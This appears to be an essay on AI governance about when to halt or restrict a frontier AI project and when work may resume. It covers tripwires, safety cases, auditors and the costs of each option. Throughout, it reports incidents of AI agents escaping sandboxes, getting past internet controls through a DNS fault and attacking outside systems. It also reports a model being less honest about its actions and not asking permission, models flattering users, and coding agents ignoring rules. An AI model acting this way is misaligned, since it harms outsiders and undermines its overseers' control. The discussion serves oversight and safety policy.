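Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, so strict rules may protect them from competition. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says Amodei's plan would let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. Hot Air says the auditors would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

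The threshold for the rules partly addresses this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups are far below this threshold. The waiting period would also restrict the leaders most if, like Anthropic's own version, it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because companies that were catching up could carry on.

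The complaint about auditors deserves a better answer. Nobody should have to rely on Anthropic's choice of evaluators, even though Hot Air is a partisan outlet and Accenture, one of the current evaluators, is a giant consulting firm that hardly belongs to a small circle of friends. A law could require auditors to disclose their ties to developers and exclude those with a stake in the result, or it could give the work to a government agency, which Amodei's June essay allows.

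### Concentrated power

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but says little about controlling the officials who could switch it off. An official with that power might use it to punish a company that had criticised the government, or spare one that had made a donation.

Restraining rival projects could concentrate power, which worries Carlsmith less within a country than between countries. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without building or flying any, and a regulator could stop an AI project without controlling a powerful model. No neutral body of that kind exists between countries. Governments might merge their work into a single project, or one country might use military superiority to make the others obey, and either would put enormous power in very few hands. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their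 powers an expiry date. He also points out that an unrestrained race could itself leave one company or government with overwhelming power.

The AI Futures Project thinks that a limit on computing power is harder for officials to abuse than a limit on estimated risk, because everyone can see whether the first applies equally, while bias in an assessor's judgment is hard to prove. But a limit on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike.

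American officials already have some of the power that Le Pogam fears. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two models out of use worldwide with an unpublished letter. A law that specified the dangers officials could act on and required them to give reasons that a court could review would leave them less room for favouritism than they have now.

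## When is a halt better than a lesser restraint, and when may work resume?

A manager, judge or official who can halt an AI project can usually impose a milder restraint instead. The right choice depends on how bad the harm could be and whether it could be reversed, which stage of the work creates it, whether the developer can fix the fault while work continues, whether the developer deserves trust, and whether a halt would only move the danger elsewhere. It helps to take these questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if the worst a model can do is misfile an invoice, there is no need to consider what rivals would do during a halt.

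This procedure applies when people have time to think. If agents are already inside somebody else's computers, the person on duty should stop them before investigating, since an unnecessary stop of a few hours does little damage.

### The harm and the stage that creates it

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for deciding which dangerous abilities to prepare for. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do without the model) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

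The last criterion is the most useful for choosing between a halt and a restraint, because monitoring protects people only if someone has time to react. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI noticed within days and brought back the old version. But if a model gives a terrorist working instructions for a virus, the company may read the conversation the next morning, too late to do anything about it. "Measurable" is a sensible criterion for deciding which tests to build, but a poor one for deciding what to stop, because a danger nobody can measure may be just as large.

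The developer has only part of the evidence about harm. Its tests may show that a model can answer hard questions about viruses, but a virologist can better judge how much of the difficulty of making a dangerous one lies in the laboratory work, and intelligence agencies know most about who might try to make one.

Evidence about which stage of training caused a fault is mostly in the developer's own records. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same pretrained base through further reinforcement learning. Cancelling the release but keeping the base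 is sensible if the fault arose in later training. If the fault was already there after pretraining, more reinforcement learning might only hide it. An outsider would need the training records to tell when the fault arose.

A failure at one stage of an AI project is not always a reason to stop the others. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment once people are using it. A hole in a research sandbox is therefore a good reason to stop training and testing there, but not to withdraw a chatbot that never depended on that sandbox. A newly discovered tendency to deceive people, however, would be a problem at every stage.

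### Repairing the fault while work continues

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tried to repair its research systems without stopping everything for long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet. It then built a narrower, more secure way to run code and let jobs resume one at a time after assessing each. It gave safety research priority in moving to the new systems. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

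The company also ran smaller training runs to test its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold. It seems better to start with a halt and then release the work that passes inspection than to start with everything running and look for reasons to stop it. Small runs are imperfect evidence, though, because OpenAI expects unfamiliar behaviour to emerge at each new level of capability.

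Continuing with better monitoring can be much cheaper than a halt. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, whereas a halt may leave expensive machines idle.

Whether this is safe depends on what else would stop an accident during the repair. Suppose agents escape a sandbox in one run in 100, and monitors miss one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. If engineers take the sandbox down and the runs continue, the figure could rise to one in 100. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it resumed its hacking tests in July.

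The engineers who maintain the system know best whether the other protections would hold. But they may be under pressure to say that they would, so the developer's character matters.

### Whether to trust the developer

A restraint requires more trust than a halt, because the developer keeps working and outsiders have to believe that it is staying within the limits. The best evidence of whether to trust a developer is how it responded to earlier warnings. That evidence usually comes from internal emails and what employees know, and it may take a whistleblower, a court or an evaluator inside the company to reveal it.

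*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the report, executives ignored them to meet release deadlines.

A general complaint about monitoring is weaker evidence than a warning about a particular break-in. OpenAI has also since scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected, and it says it now acts promptly on reported problems. But a company that ignored complaints about its monitoring before the attack should not be the only judge of that monitoring afterwards.

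Distrust of a developer does not always justify halting its work. If the fault can be repaired, an official could let the work continue with an independent engineer on site who can see the logs and stop a run. If the developer refused to admit the engineer, the official would have little alternative to a halt.

### Where the danger goes

A halt may also give an advantage to a less careful rival. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes a limit on the speed of AI development that a company could exceed if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The word "demonstrably" is important because without it, any company could claim the exception just by assuming that a rival is less cautious.

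No single company has the evidence needed to compare developers' safety standards. OpenAI complains in its statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A regulator with access to several companies could make the comparison, as could an evaluator working inside more than one.

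Danger can also shift in ways unrelated to the race. Customers who lose a monitored chatbot may turn to an open model that nobody monitors. A company that can't sell a model may give it to more of its own staff, so that the public sees less of what the model does. In both cases, the remedy to try before abandoning the restraint is to extend it to the open model or the internal use, if anyone has the authority to do so.

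### Tripwires

A company that considers these questions only when a model is ready to launch has a strong reason to find convenient answers. It can instead choose in advance a level of capability, called a tripwire, at which it must have certain protections in place or delay the work.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests six tripwire capabilities. They include being able to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction, to find or exploit valuable new software flaws much faster, and to automate AI research. He looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a lower but still real likelihood of causing more than $100 billion.

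He reserves tripwires for dangers that need difficult or expensive protections. If a quick and cheap measure would remove most of the risk, a developer should take it as soon as the danger seems somewhat plausible. By that reasoning, OpenAI did not need to wait for any threshold before monitoring its hacking tests.

A tripwire needs a test, and most of the tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were fairly easy, such as answering questions about biological weapons. A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be far from dangerous. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that can practically be run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. If it succeeds, the developer has no practical way left to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and should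 act as though the model has it. A developer can save time by first running a quicker test that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass.

Forethought's note gives a more precise tripwire for AI that speeds up AI research. It treats a tripling of a company's normal pace of software progress as very dangerous. At that pace, better methods that used to halve the computing needed for training every 12 months would halve it every four months. Because tripling might soon follow doubling, the company should pause when the pace has doubled, unless it already has strong protections. These include an outside body that approves the most important decisions and security that would keep out a government.

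To avoid reacting to a few lucky months, the note sets a threshold of three years' worth of normal progress within 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. If the computing needed normally halves each year, that means an eightfold fall. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

Anthropic may be close to this tripwire. The Associated Press reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR's measure differs from Forethought's, which uses the pace of 2020–23 as its baseline, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the tripwire. But if this rule had bound Anthropic, the company would have had to investigate at once. It also could not have claimed to have all the protections, because it admitted in August that the best government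 hackers could defeat its security.

### Fixed thresholds or judgment?

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that a company chooses it before it knows how much money a pause would lose. Outsiders can also see whether the company kept its word. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three companies' safety frameworks, finds that they already include conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer can't manage the risks.

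The threshold for a pause is hard to set. Alaga and Schuett think it should be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but they also worry that dangerous models could fail to trigger one. A capability threshold also misses dangers that don't come from a model's capabilities. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was in a badly secured sandbox, which needed fixing whether or not the model's hacking ability had passed a threshold.

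Thresholds also require judgment. In its November statement, OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language report, points out that the company did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

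A sensible compromise is to use fixed rules to start a short halt and judgment to decide what follows. If a model passes a limit eval, or an agent gets out of a sandbox, the relevant work could stop automatically for a week. Somebody would then go through the questions about harm, repair and trust. A false alarm would waste a week, but a company could not talk itself out of the initial halt.

### A worked comparison

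When the danger can be roughly measured, a calculation can help to choose between the options. In this invented example, a developer has found a fault in a model that might cause a disaster costing L dollars. Over the next few months, continuing adds no cost and carries a 2% chance of the disaster. Restricting access costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance. A halt costs $300 million and leaves a 0.1% chance, because thieves might still steal the model.

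The burden of a precaution has to include everyone's losses, as in Hand's formula. Karnofsky likewise says that a precaution should prevent expected damage greater than the burden it imposes, including delays to beneficial uses of AI.

Restriction costs $50 million and reduces the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. It is better than continuing if 1.5% of L is more than $50 million, that is, if L is above about $3.3 billion. A halt costs another $250 million and reduces the chance by a further 0.4 points, so it is better than restriction only if L is above $62.5 billion.

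If rivals gain ground during the halt and this adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, the halt leaves a 0.4% chance of disaster, only 0.1 points less than restriction. L then has to be above $250 billion to justify the halt. If the added risk were 0.4 points, the halt would be no safer than restriction, and no value of L could justify the extra money.

The table adds the cost of each option to the harm it can be expected to leave.

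| Size of disaster (L) | Continue | Restrict | Halt | Halt, with rivals' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $55 million | $301 million | $304 million |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $150 million | $320 million | $380 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $550 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| $300 billion | $6 billion | $1.55 billion | $600 million | $1.5 billion |

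A halt should be compared with restriction as well as with continuing, though people who argue about whether to stop a project often leave restriction out. In the row for $20 billion, a halt is better than continuing, as it is for any disaster above about $15.8 billion, but restriction is better still and costs a sixth as much to carry out.

A developer can also reduce the cost of a halt by preparing for it. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that companies should plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising particular release dates. If preparation cut the cost of the halt to $150 million, and rivals gained nothing, the halt would be better than restriction for disasters costing more than $25 billion, down from $62.5 billion.

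### When the sums mislead

Nobody could know that a restriction leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster. If the true chance were 1%, a halt would be worthwhile for a disaster costing more than about $28 billion. If it were 0.2%, the threshold would be $250 billion. A difference of less than one percentage point, which no existing test could measure, therefore changes the threshold by a factor of nine. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which number to investigate, but the decision to halt shouldn't rest on its result.

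A permanent loss is a problem even if the probabilities are right. An insurer can rely on averages because it takes many risks and pays for the bad years out of the good ones. If people permanently lost control of AI, no good years would follow to make up for the loss. Small risks also accumulate. If the developer carried on under its restriction for 20 equal periods, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%.

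Such a loss also has no sensible price. If L is infinite, any measure that lowers the chance of disaster by even a billionth is worth any amount of money. The answer then depends entirely on guesses about tiny probabilities, including guesses about what rivals would do.

One traditional rule for decisions without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it here would absurdly mean continuing, because a disaster is possible under all three options and the halt adds $300 million to the cost.

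A government would do better to set a ceiling in advance on the chance of permanent loss. It would then rule out any option for which the developer can't show an independent reviewer that the chance is below the ceiling. Among the remaining options, it could choose the one with the lowest expected cost. If the ceiling in the example were 0.3%, the developer would have to halt, even though restriction has a lower expected cost for most sizes of disaster.

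A developer can show that the probability of harm is below a ceiling without knowing the exact probability, as long as it has good evidence for an upper limit. For example, it may be able to show that a test network has no connection to the internet and that several other things would have to fail before anyone was hurt. If it has no such evidence, the official should treat the risk as too high for now and prefer steps that are reversible and produce information, such as a short halt or a small training run.

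Sometimes every option will exceed the ceiling. In the example, even the halt leaves a 0.4% chance once rivals' gains are counted. It would then be best to take the least dangerous option and try to restrain the rivals too. The rule is also too strict for ordinary harms, which people can repair or pay for. The sums are good enough for those.

### Safety cases

Safety cases are reasoned arguments that other industries use to present the evidence that a ceiling requires, and Carlsmith wants AI companies to make them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

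A safety case begins with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that no agent will damage computers outside the company. The supporting claims might be that agents have no route to the internet, that someone will notice within minutes if they find one, and that this person can stop them in time. A reader can then see which claim is weak. Before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it had repaired the known flaws in the barrier between its agents and the internet, but it would have had little evidence for the second and third supporting claims.

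On 28 September 2026, eight days after another agent got past its internet controls, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

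The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, somebody outside the training team would then write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. The leader in charge of the run would be accountable for the case and for any incident, and the company would consider this when judging that person's performance.

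The dissent is probably the most valuable part, because people who want to start a training run will look for reasons to think it safe, and the dissenter has to look for reasons to think it isn't. The vetoes are useful too, although everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and reports to the same chief executive. Thezvi would extend the vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

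Thezvi also criticises the guidelines for not counting attempted misbehaviour as an incident if something prevents it or the model gives up. This is a good point, because a failed attempt to break out is a warning about the next one, much like the first agent's probing of the package service in May. He doubts that even the full list would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system, partly because nobody can be sure of having listed every danger, but he still considers it far better than current practice.

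The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September training guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November OpenAI said a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These reviews fill much of the gap if the committee is willing to refuse approval, but they don't cover pretraining.

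### Conditions for restarting

A safety case can serve as the test for ending a halt. Before work resumes, the developer should at least have found the fault and tested the repair, an independent reviewer should be satisfied, and monitoring should be in place to catch the next failure.

Finding the fault means finding both the security hole and what led the agent to exploit it. OpenAI's guidelines ask researchers to look for the cause of serious misbehaviour in the training itself. One method is to repeat part of the training with something left out and see whether the behaviour disappears. Another is to rerun the model many times from the same point to see how often it repeats the behaviour. If the behaviour remains whatever the researchers leave out, they haven't found the cause, and a restart would rely entirely on containment.

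The repair needs a test that it could plausibly fail. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If none succeeds in 3,000 independent attempts, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, about ten of every 10,000 agents would escape, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. A more capable model might also find a route that the testers' models missed.

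The independent person should not depend on the developer for a job or a bonus. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, but they don't appear to give the auditors a veto. Forethought's note would require a responsible outside organisation to approve high-stakes decisions, including decisions to rapidly improve a model's capabilities. It adds that outside approval would reassure competitors, who might otherwise take risks because they assumed the company was doing so.

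Monitoring has to include the power to stop the work. Under the guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the company keeps the agents' records in a form that nobody can alter. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can, within 35 seconds, stop a research job's models from producing anything further. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. After one of his or her coding agents twice ignored a rule written in capital letters, the Tech Trenches blogger concluded that only controls built into the code are binding.

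Restarting in stages allows the developer to test the monitors. The developer can begin with a small run, a few agents and no internet access, then expand if nothing goes wrong. Perez describes the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a reopening in steps that depended on evidence, and he observes that laws on stopping AI barely address reopening. None of the forty documents he surveyed fully explains what to preserve during a stop or when operation may resume.

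Permission to restart should also be revocable. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run at once if somebody discovers a new flaw that undermines the safety case.

### Dates and missing standards

It is a mistake to resume work just because a set date has arrived. Six weeks is enough to repair some faults but far too short for others, and nobody can tell how long the repairs will take when the halt begins. A company that has announced a date will have booked computers and told investors, so it will be inclined to conclude that the repairs are finished. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by leaving itself free to extend its pretraining delay past January.

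OpenAI set a condition for ending its widest pause, but no date. In November the company disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the escape of 20 September, much less than the six weeks one outsider had guessed. The agent had used a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and engineers might well have fixed that fault in a few days. It is harder to judge whether 11 days was long enough to find other escape routes. OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines during the pause, but it does not appear to have published a safety case for the restart.

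The opposite error is to halt work without setting a standard for resuming it, so that it never resumes. In September, according to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. Unless the order also specified what the guardrails had to achieve, a third party that disliked AI could withhold approval indefinitely, and one that wanted OpenAI's business could grant it in a day. The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service because regulators had listed the changes it needed, while the first ban on deepwater drilling failed in court partly because it lacked such details.

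A date is still useful as a deadline for review. By then, whoever ordered the halt should have to say in writing which conditions the developer has met and what evidence is missing. If the reviewers can't agree, work should resume under restrictions unless they fear a permanent harm that people could not repair or compensate for. In that case the halt should continue until the next review, and the developer should know exactly what it has to show.
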